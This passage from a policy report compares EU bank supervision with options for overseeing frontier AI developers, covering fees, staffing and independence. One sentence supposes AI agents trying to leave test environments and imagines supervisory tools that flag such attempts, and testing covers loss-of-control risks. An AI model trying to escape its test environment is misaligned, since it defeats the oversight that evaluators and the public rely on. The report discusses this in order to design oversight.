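A deeper objection is that these buffers don't absorb losses. Bank capital covers a loss after everything else has failed, whereas network isolation and audits only make a loss less likely, and there is nothing behind them if they fail. Supervisors can also estimate risk weights for banks from long records of bad loans, and no such record exists for rogue AI agents. The lack of data is less serious than it sounds, because the first international capital standard, agreed in 1988, used a few crude weights and a minimum ratio of 8% that negotiators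 had settled among themselves. Supervisors refined it over the following decades. But the crude weights also did damage. Government bonds counted as riskless, so banks bought large amounts of them, which helped tie Spain's banks to its government in 2012. An early AI formula would have similar blind spots, and developers would find them quickly.

Mehta wants to begin with a voluntary pilot. That would be a good way to learn whether the measures can be calculated, but a developer would have most reason to leave during a race, when the requirements were tightening. To make the buffers binding in the EU, legislators would have to write the link between scores and controls into law, because Article 93 ties risk-reduction measures to an evaluation of the individual model. If legislators fixed the formula themselves, even an agency could probably apply it under the Meroni doctrine. Deciding when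 a surge in capabilities justifies stricter controls for everyone would involve much more discretion, so that decision would have to stay with the Commission.

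## Staff, money and technical expertise

Joint supervisory teams for the largest euro-area banks averaged about 44 full-time staff per bank, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016). The Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models had 36 people to cover all developers when its powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Money could close part of this gap, and the EU's financial supervisors already raise it from the firms they supervise. It is harder to find people who can test a frontier model and do not already work for a company that makes one.

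### Who pays for financial supervision

The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025, according to its *Annual Report on supervisory activities 2025*, and has set a ceiling of €706.7 million for 2026. In 2021 it spent €577.5 million, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023). Banks pay the full cost of supervision. The ECB bills them for its actual costs a few months after the end of the year, as its *Total annual fees* explains. For 2025, the significant banks paid 95.5% and the thousands of smaller ones paid the rest.

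A bank's fee has a fixed part and a variable part. All significant banks together pay a total T, which was €659.1 million for 2025. They share 10% of it equally, with a discount for the smallest, and the other 90% in proportion to their size and risk:

fee = 0.1 × T ÷ N + 0.9 × T × ½ × (a + r).

N is the number of significant banks, 113 at the start of 2025, a is the bank's share of all their assets, and r is its share of their risk-weighted assets. If the imaginary bank has €300 billion in assets and €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, and the significant banks have €27 trillion and €9 trillion in total, both shares are about 1.1%. The bank then pays roughly €0.6 million for the fixed part and €6.6 million for the variable part, or €7.2 million in all, which is €24 for every million euros of assets. Across the significant banks, the fees equal 0.19% of administrative expenses and depreciation,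 so they are a minor expense, though some banks complain about them.

Fines do not reduce the fees. The ECB books penalties, €28.5 million in 2025, as ordinary income, so its supervisors have no budgetary reason to look for breaches. The €689.8 million in fees is less than the full cost of the system, because national authorities pay the staff they contribute to the joint teams.

AMLA had 120 staff at the end of 2025 and plans to have 432 by the end of 2027, just before it begins supervising firms directly. Its budget rises from €13.6 million in 2025 to €96.0 million in 2028, according to AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026). Until 2028, taxpayers fund nearly all of the budget, mainly through the EU, and Germany contributes a total of €20 million as host country. From 2028, AMLA is due to collect €65.2 million a year in fees from firms. The 40 firms it supervises directly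 will not be the only ones to pay, because the fees also cover its oversight of national supervisors.

ESMA's 2026 budget is €91.6 million, of which national authorities contribute €35.0 million and the EU €22.1 million, according to ESMA's *Budget 2026* (2026). Supervised firms pay about €31 million under 13 headings, and credit rating agencies pay the most, €11.5 million. ESMA also charges "critical" technology providers, such as cloud companies, on which banks and other financial firms depend and which the EU's financial supervisors jointly oversee. These fees rose from €0.6 million in ESMA's 2025 budget to €3.1 million in 2026.

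| | Yearly cost | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB supervision | €689.8 million (2025) | 1,073 posts approved for 2015, plus national staff in joint teams | Fees from all banks |
| AMLA | €96.0 million (2028 plan) | 432 (end of 2027) | Fees, about two-thirds |
| ESMA | €91.6 million (2026) | 415, including 35 seconded national experts | National authorities, fees and the EU |

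### Hiring before the first day

The ECB began recruiting in 2013, before the SSM's founding regulation was in force. It ran 113 calls for staff and received 25,000 applications. By the end of 2014, weeks after it took over supervision, it had filled about 85% of the 1,073 posts approved for 2015. The auditors compared a sample of CVs with the job requirements and found that the people hired had the right skills. This was quick for a public body, but the ECB could recruit from 19 countries that had employed bank supervisors for decades, and many of those supervisors wanted to move to Frankfurt.

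Training was slower. The ECB offered courses in drafting, management and its own computer systems, but nearly two years after supervision began it still had no compulsory technical curriculum for supervisors. The auditors thought this risky because the recruits came from many national systems with different rules. New staff learned much of the job together during the 2014 examination of the banks, an expensive form of training. The ECB now runs an induction programme and a foundation programme meant to give all supervisors the same technical grounding.

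AMLA has had more time but similar trouble recruiting. It needs five to six months to recruit someone from outside, and it expected about a third of its 2026 hires to start only towards the end of the year. It gave up €600,000 of its 2025 budget because recruits arrived later than planned.

### What the auditors found

The ECB estimated how many staff it needed by asking national authorities how many people they already had working on the large banks, then adding its own. It aimed for teams with one ECB supervisor for every three national ones, but never explained why. At that ratio, its 403 budgeted posts in the teams would have needed 1,209 national supervisors alongside them. The national authorities offered 1,005 in October 2013 and 834 in June 2014. The ECB said the drop was partly a correction, because the earlier figure had included inspectors and other specialists. By January 2015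 the number was 801.

The ECB wrote to 21 national authorities in September 2015 and asked 12 of them for more people. Six agreed to the full request, and the others eventually agreed to part of it. Some members of the ECB's supervisory board objected that they had never promised any staff and had only answered a survey. The ECB could do little, because no law fixed how many people a national authority had to provide, and each authority could reassign its staff at any time. In the same letters, the ECB estimated that it had only about 60% as much capacity per bank for ongoing supervision as its American counterparts.

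On-site inspections depended even more on national staff. ECB staff led 29 of the 235 inspections between January and October 2015, and national authorities supplied 92% of the inspectors. The home or host country's supervisor usually led the inspection, so the people who gathered the evidence often worked for the authority that had supervised the bank before 2014. This could lead to the weak inspections that Carletti and colleagues modelled.

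The auditors also criticised the ECB for not basing its staff numbers on the work it planned to do. Four months after the ECB took over supervision, the directorates that ran the joint teams asked for 117 more posts. The smallest teams were worst off, and one coordinator led five of them.

The ECB has since paid more inspectors itself, and it spent €104.5 million on inspections in 2025. But the auditors raised staffing again in 2023, when they judged the ECB too lenient with the riskiest lenders, too slow over capital decisions and sometimes short of supervisors, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). More staff might have sped up the decisions, but the leniency probably also had other causes, since a team that knows a bank is weak can still hesitate to say so. The ECB has also tried to reduce the work its staff must do. Under the approach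 in its *Streamlining supervision* (2025), a team does not have to examine every risk at every bank with the same intensity each year.

### What the AI Office has

Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office...* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit probably reflects a different date or way of counting. The rest of the Office works on matters such as research funding, support for European AI companies and the Act's rules for AI systems, so dividing 140 by the number of developers would be misleading.

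The Office can also draw on outside advisers. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) described the scientific panel as 60 leading international experts who advise on models, their classification and systemic risks, and methods of assessment. A separate advisory forum has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry. The panel gives the Commission inexpensive advice from people it could never hire full-time. But a professor who spends a few days a month on the panel cannot spend three weeks testing a model for harmful behaviour.

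Contractors do part of the testing. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with evaluations, divided by type of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Contractors can supply a rare skill within months, but the Office still needs staff who understand the subject well enough to judge whether an evaluation is good. The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory tasks in 2025, and has been replacing some of the consultants who worked on inspections with its own staff.

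Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Testers need little hardware to send prompts to a model running on the developer's computers. They need their own computers when they test a model whose weights are public, or when they retrain a model to see what it can do without its safeguards. The EU co-owns several supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 AI chips. But scientists and companies compete for time on them, and a supervisor that has to test a model before its release cannot wait for a slot.

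Pay is harder to fix because EU staff rules set salaries by grade, so a machine-learning engineer earns the same as a lawyer in the same grade. AMLA's plan for 2028 implies about €167,000 a year per employee, including the employer's costs, and ESMA's 2026 budget about €148,000. That is good pay in most professions, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much, often partly in shares. Some will accept less because they want to work on safety, or on something more influential than a new product. A supervisor can recruit a few dozen people that way, but probably not several hundred.

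The AI Act provides no supervisory fee, so the Commission's general budget funds the AI Office, which competes for that money with farming, research and everything else the EU does. In July 2025 the Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, and every government has to agree to the total. AMLA's plan includes €26.9 million from that budget in 2028, but AMLA's fees will cover most of its costs whatever governments decide.

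Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the Commission for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. The first fees, for 2024, came to about €45 million. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had set out the method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error. The cap itself is a bigger problem for AI, because a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs, and several leading AI developers have spent far more than they earned.

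### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with money from a £100 million taskforce. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. A government-approved allowance for technical skills lets it pay specialists up to about £145,000, well above ordinary civil service scales. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, and it has had a few dozen staff inside the federal standards agency.

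| | Staff | Budget | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, of whom over 40 on AI safety (2026) | Part of the Commission's budget | On request, backed by fines since August 2026 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | By agreement with developers | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A few dozen (2025) | Up to $10 million (2024) | By agreement with developers | No |

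Both institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in 2024, when the AI Office was still hiring its first specialists. The institutes had no means of penalising a company that refused. Developers cooperated partly because the testing produced useful findings and partly because they wanted good relations with the two governments. Each arrangement is voluntary, however, so a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

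The EU, by contrast, gained legal powers before it had many testers. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Virkkunen pointed out that from August the Office could require such access. If the Office's staff can't make good use of a model, its developer may comply only with the letter of a request and learn that the Office is easy to satisfy. The size of the British institute suggests that a state can build a respectable testing body in about two years if it relaxes its pay rules.

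### An estimate for frontier developers

In March 2016 the joint teams covered 129 banking groups with 455 full-time posts from the ECB and 846 from national authorities. Teams averaged about ten posts, from 44 at the largest groups to fewer than five at the smallest.

Teams also rely on specialists from outside the team, such as inspectors, lawyers and experts on risk models. All 1,073 of the ECB's approved posts, the 846 national team members and about 1,300 national specialists add up to roughly 3,200 people, or 25 per bank. The figure per bank is somewhat too high because some of these people also work on smaller banks.

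This estimate assumes that the EU has ten frontier developers to supervise. A sensible minimum cost is €222,000 per staff member, which both AMLA's 2028 plan and ESMA's 2026 budget imply once rent and computers are included. Higher pay, computing time and outside testing might raise it to €400,000.

| Ratio taken from bank supervision | People per developer | People for ten developers | Yearly cost at €222,000 each | Yearly cost at €400,000 each |
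|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average joint team | 10 | 101 | €22 million | €40 million |
| Average team and specialists | 25 | 250 | €56 million | €100 million |
| Team for the largest banks, without specialists | 44 | 436 | €97 million | €174 million |

The AI Office's safety unit has 36 to 40 people, or about four per developer, which is fewer than the average team for the smallest group of significant banks. To match even the lowest row of the table, the unit would have to more than double in size.

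Suppose the ten developers together earn €100 billion a year from AI, and that supervision costs €100 million. A fee of 0.1% of that turnover would cover it:

€100 million ÷ €100 billion = 0.001.

At 0.1%, a developer with €500 million in revenue would pay €500,000 and one with €30 billion would pay €30 million. If legislators charge only EU sales, and these are a fifth of the total, the rate must rise to 0.5% to raise the same amount. If they charge the whole turnover of groups such as Google's parent company, it falls to a few thousandths of a per cent. A fee on turnover also applies to companies that make no profit.

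The rate looks affordable on any of these assumptions. Developers would have more reason to object to the extra tests and questions that a larger budget would fund.

### Where the bank ratio misleads

For some tasks, supervising ten developers takes less than a tenth of the staff needed to supervise a hundred banks, but for others it takes just as many. Designing a reliable test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, for example, takes the same work for three developers as for thirty. Suppose this shared work takes 100 people and each developer needs another 10. Ten developers would then need 200 people and three would need 130, whereas a fixed ratio of 25 per firm would give only 75 for the three. A supervisor with few firms therefore looks overstaffed by banking standards even when it is not.

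Banks also change slowly. The ECB can review a bank once a year because last year's figures are still a good guide. If ten AI developers each release four important models or updates a year, there are 40 to examine. If a thorough examination takes eight people six weeks (48 person-weeks) and each person works 44 weeks a year, the 40 examinations would need about 44 people. That is more than the whole unit of 36, and it doesn't include the work of writing decisions, reading incident reports or checking models that developers use only internally. The number of releases would be a better basis for staffing than the number of firms.

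The SSM ratio comes from a system that its auditors considered understaffed. Raising it to the American level gives about 17 people per firm in the teams alone (10 divided by 0.6).

The ECB could hire from national supervisors, whose staff already knew how to examine a bank's accounts. Nobody had supervised frontier models before, so most people who know them well work for developers or a small number of research groups. A supervisor that doubles its budget may only bid up the pay of the same few hundred candidates. It could instead train its own staff by hiring good engineers and physicists and giving them a year of practice on older models. That is slower, but it adds to the supply, and British and American testers could do some of the teaching.

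### Joint teams with national institutes

Some member states have bodies that could contribute staff. France set up INESIA in 2025 to coordinate AI evaluation among several public research and security bodies, and Spain has an AI supervisory agency in A Coruña. Others have strong cybersecurity agencies or defence laboratories. A joint team for one developer might consist of a coordinator and five engineers from the AI Office, a French specialist in model evaluation, a German cybersecurity expert and a Dutch chemist with a security clearance. The chemist may be the most valuable member, because the AI Office cannot demand knowledge that governments withhold for security reasons, but a government may be willing to lend someone who has it.

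Joint teams would also help the national authorities. An official who spends two years testing a model in Brussels and then returns to Warsaw will be better at judging a recruitment tool built on that model.

The SSM's experience suggests that, in such an arrangement, national authorities should commit in writing to provide a set number of people for a fixed term, and the coordinator should have a formal say in their appraisals. In the auditors' survey, 80% of national authorities that answered had received feedback from the ECB on their staff, but only a third used it in their own reviews. The EU should also pay their salaries. The ECB agreed in 2015 to reimburse travel for cross-border inspections but not salaries, and five of the seven national authorities that answered the auditors' question wanted salaries covered too. The newer scheme for overseeing critical technology providers goes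 further. Since January 2026, the European Supervisory Authority in charge of a provider has reimbursed the ECB for the experts it lends to the examination team.

Many national AI authorities are barely staffed, so if Brussels borrows their few experts, national supervision of AI systems gets weaker, even if the authorities are paid for them. Joint teams are therefore most useful where countries have people with rare knowledge who do not work on AI full-time, such as virologists and reactor engineers. Compatriots dominated the teams for the largest banks, but this would rarely happen with frontier developers, because few EU countries are home to one. France would be the exception, so a French official should not lead the team for Mistral.

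### Can AI do some of the work?

The ECB already uses AI for parts of supervision. Its text-analysis platform, Athena, uses language models to search and summarise documents. Supervisors also have assistants that answer questions about data and help to review files. Another program, Navi, maps links between banks to show how a problem at one might spread. According to the ECB's report, such tools speed up access to information and make analysis more consistent, leaving supervisors more time for judgement. The ECB's costs still rose in 2025, partly because it was investing in technology and had taken on new tasks.

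AI tools suit the AI Office's work in some ways better than a bank supervisor's, because the Office has to examine software, which other software can test thousands of times overnight. A program could try a hundred thousand variations of a dangerous request on a new model. It could also read every action an AI agent took during a month of internal testing, which no human team could do, and mark the ones that look like an attempt to leave the test environment.

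The best tools come from the companies the Office supervises. If the Office uses one developer's model to examine a competitor's, it gives the first developer a contract and possibly access to confidential material. If it uses a developer's model to examine another model from that developer, it may miss errors that both share. The Office could protect confidential material by running an open-weight model on publicly owned computers, but such models are some months behind the best. Comparing results from two or three tools by different makers would be safer, though it would add work.

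AI also speeds up the developers, who use it to write code and run experiments. If the Office's tools double what each official can examine while the number of releases also doubles, the shortage remains. The tools also shift officials' work towards checking what the tools find. If a program flags 100 suspicious events a day and an expert needs half an hour for each, checking them takes 50 hours a day. That would occupy about seven people full-time, all skilled enough to recognise the one event that matters.

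## Independence and accountability

A supervisor with enough experts can still go wrong if a minister, a trade negotiator or a large firm can change its decisions. In March 2025 the ECB allowed UniCredit, an Italian bank, to raise its stake in Commerzbank to just under 30%. The German government openly opposed a takeover but could not stop the approval. The officials who made that decision are unelected, so the law also requires them to explain their decisions and lets banks appeal.

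### How the ECB keeps governments at a distance

The EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from any government or EU institution. Governments wrote that rule mainly with interest rates in mind. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013*, which created the Single Supervisory Mechanism, applies the same rule to supervision. The ECB also sets its own budget and bills banks for supervision, so no finance minister can punish it by cutting its funds.

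The chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board serves a single five-year term. The ECB proposes a candidate, the European Parliament must approve the candidate, and the Council then makes the appointment, so no institution can choose the chair alone. The vice-chair is appointed in the same way. Parliament approved a second term for Frank Elderson as vice-chair on 10 February 2026, and the Council of the European Union (2026) appointed him a week later. The vice-chair must be a member of the ECB's Executive Board, so his term ends when he has to leave that board in December 2028. The Council can remove a chair early only for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post, and only if the ECB proposes it.

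The Supervisory Board has a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one national supervisor from each participating country. With 21 countries, the national supervisors have 21 of the 27 votes. Article 26 of the regulation requires all members to act in the interest of the Union as a whole. The European Banking Authority's board was under a similar duty when it voted down the Danske finding in 2019, so the wording alone probably protects little. Other differences between the two boards matter more. ECB staff write the draft decisions, and if the six ECB members agree, they need only eight national supervisors to reach the 14 votes required.

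The Supervisory Board cannot formally adopt a decision, because the treaties name only the Governing Council and the Executive Board as the ECB's decision-making bodies. Legislators therefore created the "non-objection procedure", which the ECB's *SSM legal framework for banking supervision* describes. The Supervisory Board's draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects. The Council has at most ten working days to do so, or 48 hours in an emergency, and must give its reasons in writing. The governors of the national central banks sit on the Council with the Executive Board, so a governor who wants to protect a bank has to win a majority there for an objection.

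The ECB lets managers decide some routine matters because sending them all through two boards takes time. *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank on delegation of powers* (2026) allows heads of work units to approve mergers that have little effect on a bank's capital, liquidity and governance. Refusals and sensitive cases still go to the boards.

The Governing Council also sets interest rates, which creates a conflict of interest. If inflation called for higher rates that would make weak banks fail, the Council might keep rates too low to avoid being blamed for the failures. The regulation therefore requires separate staff and reporting lines for supervision, and separate Governing Council meetings with their own agendas. The same governors attend both kinds of meeting, so the separation is weaker at the top than among the staff.

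### How the ECB answers for its decisions

The chair of the Supervisory Board, Claudia Buch, appears before the European Parliament's economic committee at least twice a year and presents an annual report. Members can also send written questions, and the committee's leaders can hear confidential matters in closed meetings. The European Parliament's *Banking Union* (2025) tracks these hearings and the research the committee commissions from outside experts to prepare for them. National parliaments can also invite the chair.

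Parliament cannot dismiss the chair or change a decision on a bank, but its criticism can influence the ECB. In October 2017 the ECB published a draft on how quickly banks should cover new bad loans. Parliament's president, Antonio Tajani, objected that only legislators could impose such a rule on all banks. In the final text of March 2018, the ECB stressed that its expectations were not binding and would guide talks with each bank. They also took effect three months later than planned.

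A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision can first turn to the Administrative Board of Review. Its five members have experience in banking and work neither for the ECB nor for a national supervisor. The bank has a month to apply, and the panel has two months to say whether the ECB followed the law and its own procedures. The Supervisory Board must then prepare a new decision, which can repeat, amend or withdraw the old one. The panel cannot overrule the ECB, which also appoints the panel's members, so a bank may doubt how much a review will help. But a review is much cheaper than a lawsuit, and it lets the ECB correct a mistake without losing in court.

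The bank can also sue in the EU's General Court, with or without asking the panel first. Six French banks won there in 2018. French law makes them pass part of their customers' savings to a state institution, and the banks had asked the ECB to leave this money out of a calculation that limits how much they can borrow. The judges accepted that the ECB could refuse, but found that its reasons would have ruled out almost every such request and that it had not looked closely enough at how these savings work. Judges give the ECB wide discretion in assessing risk, but they are much stricter about whether it examined the case properly.

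### National supervisors on the ESA boards

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), which founded the EBA, gives the votes on its main board to the heads of the national authorities, and the founding laws of the other two ESAs do the same. The chair runs the board's meetings but has no vote in them. Most decisions need a simple majority, but draft rules and guidelines need a qualified majority, which gives large countries more weight.

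ESMA's main board also decides whether to fine a credit rating agency. This has worked tolerably, partly because few national supervisors have a rating agency they want to protect. They are more likely to want to protect a stock exchange. If ESMA took over supervising large trading venues under its present rules, an exchange's former national supervisor would vote on how ESMA treats the exchange.

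Under the ministers' October compromise, the market integration and supervision package would move these decisions from the national heads to a full-time chair and five independent members. Those six would have no national authority to defend and, with no other job, could meet every week. Leaving rulemaking to the national heads makes sense, because their knowledge of local markets is most useful for that work.

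Creating an executive board leaves open who chooses its members, and governments care a lot about such posts. In 2019 Romania tried to stop its own former anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, from becoming the EU's first chief prosecutor. She got the job mainly because the European Parliament insisted.

The ESAs' joint Board of Appeal is stronger than the ECB's review panel, because its findings bind the authority. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing credit ratings without authorisation. The Board of Appeal agreed in 2019 that the banks had broken the rules but not that they had been negligent, and ESMA had to drop the fines.

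### Independence from the firms

Supervisors need independence from industry as well as from governments. In 2020 the EBA's executive director, Adam Farkas, left to run a lobby group for large banks. The EBA allowed the move with conditions, and the European Ombudsman later found that the EBA should have forbidden it. A frontier AI supervisor would face such moves more often, because it would compete with developers for the same few people. A long ban on these moves would protect the supervisor's decisions but discourage applicants.

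Companies can also influence a supervisor through experts and ordinary lobbying. According to a campaign group's figures cited in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), the digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021. Zenner and Koomen want outside advisers to list their commercial ties in a standing register and to wait before advising on a former client. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, the Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers called for Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The AI Office could do that with its own testers and computers while remaining part of the Commission.

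### The AI Office's two jobs

The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* made it part of the Commission's own administration, so it has no legal personality, board or budget of its own. It is well protected from government pressure, because the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, as they do the ECB.

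The difficulty is that the Commission also promotes AI. According to the European Commission's *What the EU does*, the Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes the development and adoption of AI in Europe. One of its original units monitors AI investment, encourages companies to use AI and supports new computing centres, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the Office advised the EU to strengthen its ability to access and benefit from frontier models. An office that promotes AI adoption may hesitate to restrict a model that European companies already use, or to fine Mistral.

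Combining these jobs does have benefits. Officials who talk to start-ups learn which rules are unclear, and a single department can fix faults in a law that its own cases reveal. The ECB also benefits from knowing both banks and monetary policy, yet legislators required it to separate bank supervision from monetary policy. The AI Act contains no such rule for the Office.

The 27 commissioners sit above the Office and share responsibility for the Commission's decisions. One of them, Maroš Šefčovič, handles trade with the United States. Media reports in 2025 said he had lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would endanger the trade truce with Washington (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*). The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion within days of those reports. In early 2026, according to Zenner and Koomen,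 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of another Google fine that the competition department had already prepared.

The Commission has also acted despite pressure. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and officials said the next month that they would step up enforcement against platforms despite American opposition, according to PYMNTS's *EU Plans to Step Up Enforcement of Digital Rules* (2026). These cases show that trade can affect when the Commission decides, but they are weaker evidence that trade changes what it decides. None of them concerned AI models.

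The Commission says its digital rules are not negotiable in trade talks. It has not offered to give up its powers over AI, and in the AI Omnibus it asked for more. Zenner and Koomen report that Commission insiders stress the benefits of keeping policy and enforcement in one institution, but counter that the AI Office and the teams for the EU's platform laws have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes. The Commission must evaluate its own department, assessing by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency.

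The Commission's defenders have a good point about accountability, since members of Parliament can question the responsible commissioner. According to Agence Europe, a question from the Polish member Piotr Müller produced the Office's staff figures. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, which it cannot do to the ECB. But it has never done so, and it is unlikely to dismiss all 27 commissioners because one AI case went badly.

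### Bruegel's case for delegation

Bruegel, which wants an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, uses a simple game to explain how delegation could help against American threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to respond with tariffs. If the EU enforces, it gains B and the United States loses L. In a trade war, the EU loses D(EU), which is greater than B, and the United States loses D(US). The table uses the invented values B = 3, L = 2, D(EU) = 5 and D(US) = 4.

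| | United States imposes tariffs | United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU +3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not the United States imposes tariffs, and the United States does better without tariffs, so the EU enforces and no trade war follows. If the United States convinces the EU that it will retaliate against any enforcement, the EU has to choose between a payoff of −2 for enforcing and 0 for not enforcing, so it gives way. An independent agency removes that choice, because the politicians who receive the threat cannot stop the case. The United States then gets −6 if it retaliates and −2 if it does not.

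This depends on the US government wanting to avoid its own tariffs. A president who gains votes from a trade war may impose them anyway, leaving the EU stuck at −2 with no one able to call off the case. The US could also target whatever politicians still control, such as the agency's budget or the law itself. Bruegel accepts that threats would continue. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation into X by Ofcom, a regulator that British ministers do not control.

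Bruegel also warns of the opposite danger, that the Commission could use vague rules to hold back foreign competitors, though it concedes there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced the digital laws wrongly. It cites mixed evidence from elsewhere on formal independence. In a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, the formally independent ones had a better reputation, but two other studies found no benefit where governments kept informal control.

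The agency Bruegel proposes would copy AMLA. It would have a general board of national authorities and a small executive board that decides cases. Companies could appeal to an internal review board and then to the EU courts. The Commission would keep the power to designate the platforms. Bruegel estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff for 21 platforms and search engines, and would take three to four years to set up.

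Bruegel would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now, so that people with enforcement experience stay close to those who write the law while it keeps changing. The dispute over models in testing strengthens this argument, because officials who have worked on the July 2026 incidents could help draft a better clause.

An agency can still have a say in legislation, however. The EU has to consult the ECB on proposed laws in its field, and the ESAs draft detailed rules. Legislators could give an AI agency the same rights. Making up for the loss of a commissioner is harder, since an agency's director does not take part when the Commission decides on budgets or its position towards the United States.

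### The Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner, who works for a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen propose three steps. The first, in 2027, is a forum where EU bodies for data protection, platforms, AI and other digital fields would share information. The Commission would chair it without a vote. The second is an agency for AI, and the third is a treaty change that would allow fully independent enforcers.

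For the second step, Zenner and Koomen would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. The new agency would enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the two main platform laws, and parts of data law where national enforcement has failed. It would investigate, inspect and impose fines, but like Bruegel, Zenner and Koomen would leave designation to the Commission.

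The agency's executive board would have a chair and five full-time members, no two of them from the same country, and a Commission representative without a vote. Nobody who holds political office or a senior Commission post could become chair. Candidates would need at least six years in a leading national enforcement job. A company could appeal to an internal board and then to the General Court. The founding law would set a deadline for each stage of a case, and if the agency missed one without good reason, the appeal board could impose a date.

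The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, with joint teams that include national officials. Zenner and Koomen allot 140 people to the 10 to 14 companies that make general-purpose models or process data on a large scale. That is at least ten people per company, which matches the average joint team for a large bank.

HaDEA is probably less of a shortcut than has been suggested. Its staff are good at running grants, but about 350 of the new agency's people would come from the Commission's enforcement teams. An executive agency cannot lawfully fine companies, so Parliament and Council would still have to pass a founding law and amend several others. HaDEA does offer offices, payroll and accounts, and the political advantage that nobody can call it a new body. At AMLA's pace of about six and a half years from proposal to first supervision, an agency proposed in mid-2027 would start work at the end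 of 2033, though moving existing teams should be faster.

Leaving designation with the Commission also exposes those decisions to political pressure. This matters less for AI than for platforms, because the compute threshold covers most leading models automatically. But the Commission would still rule on developers' attempts to rebut the presumption, and American diplomats could lobby it over those rulings.

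### Other proposals

In *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE attributes inconsistent decisions partly to poor coordination between regulators, and it sees the Commission's current review of digital laws as an opportunity for reform. CERRE has also proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement against platforms and model developers. The agency would work with merged national regulators, as the ECB does with national bank supervisors. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise.

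Parliament wanted an independent AI Office in 2023, before the Act was adopted. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, welcomed this in *The case for an EU AI Agency*, partly because checking AI directly is technically hard. Governments have usually been less enthusiastic. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel, but Ireland and Germany have defended their national regulators against earlier plans.

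### A ring-fenced office

The Commission already contains an office that is independent in its casework. OLAF, the anti-fraud office, investigates misuse of EU money, including by Commission staff. By law, its director-general takes no instructions from the Commission on investigations, serves one seven-year term, and can sue the Commission for interfering. Five outsiders monitor whether it stays independent. OLAF only makes recommendations, though, so its independence takes less power from the commissioners than an independent power to fine would.

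The AI Office's enforcement staff could get similar protection, with their own head and budget line, and a reporting line separate from the units that promote AI. The commissioners would still have to approve any fine, because the EU courts require them to adopt such decisions together. The ECB's non-objection procedure could be a model for limiting their power to delay. Suppose the enforcement staff propose a €500 million fine on an American developer. At present, the Commission can hold the draft for months during trade talks without disclosing that it exists. Under a non-objection rule, the fine would be adopted unless the commissioners rejected it within ten working days and published their reasons. Many Commission decisions already pass in writing if no commissioner objects by a deadline, so the main change would be the duty to publish reasons.

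The Commission could introduce most of this itself within months, but it could abolish it just as quickly. OLAF's protection lasts because it is in a law that the Commission cannot change alone. Ring-fencing also does little to prevent informal pressure on enforcement staff before they finish a draft.

### Comparing the designs

| | Independence | Expertise | Speed to set up | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
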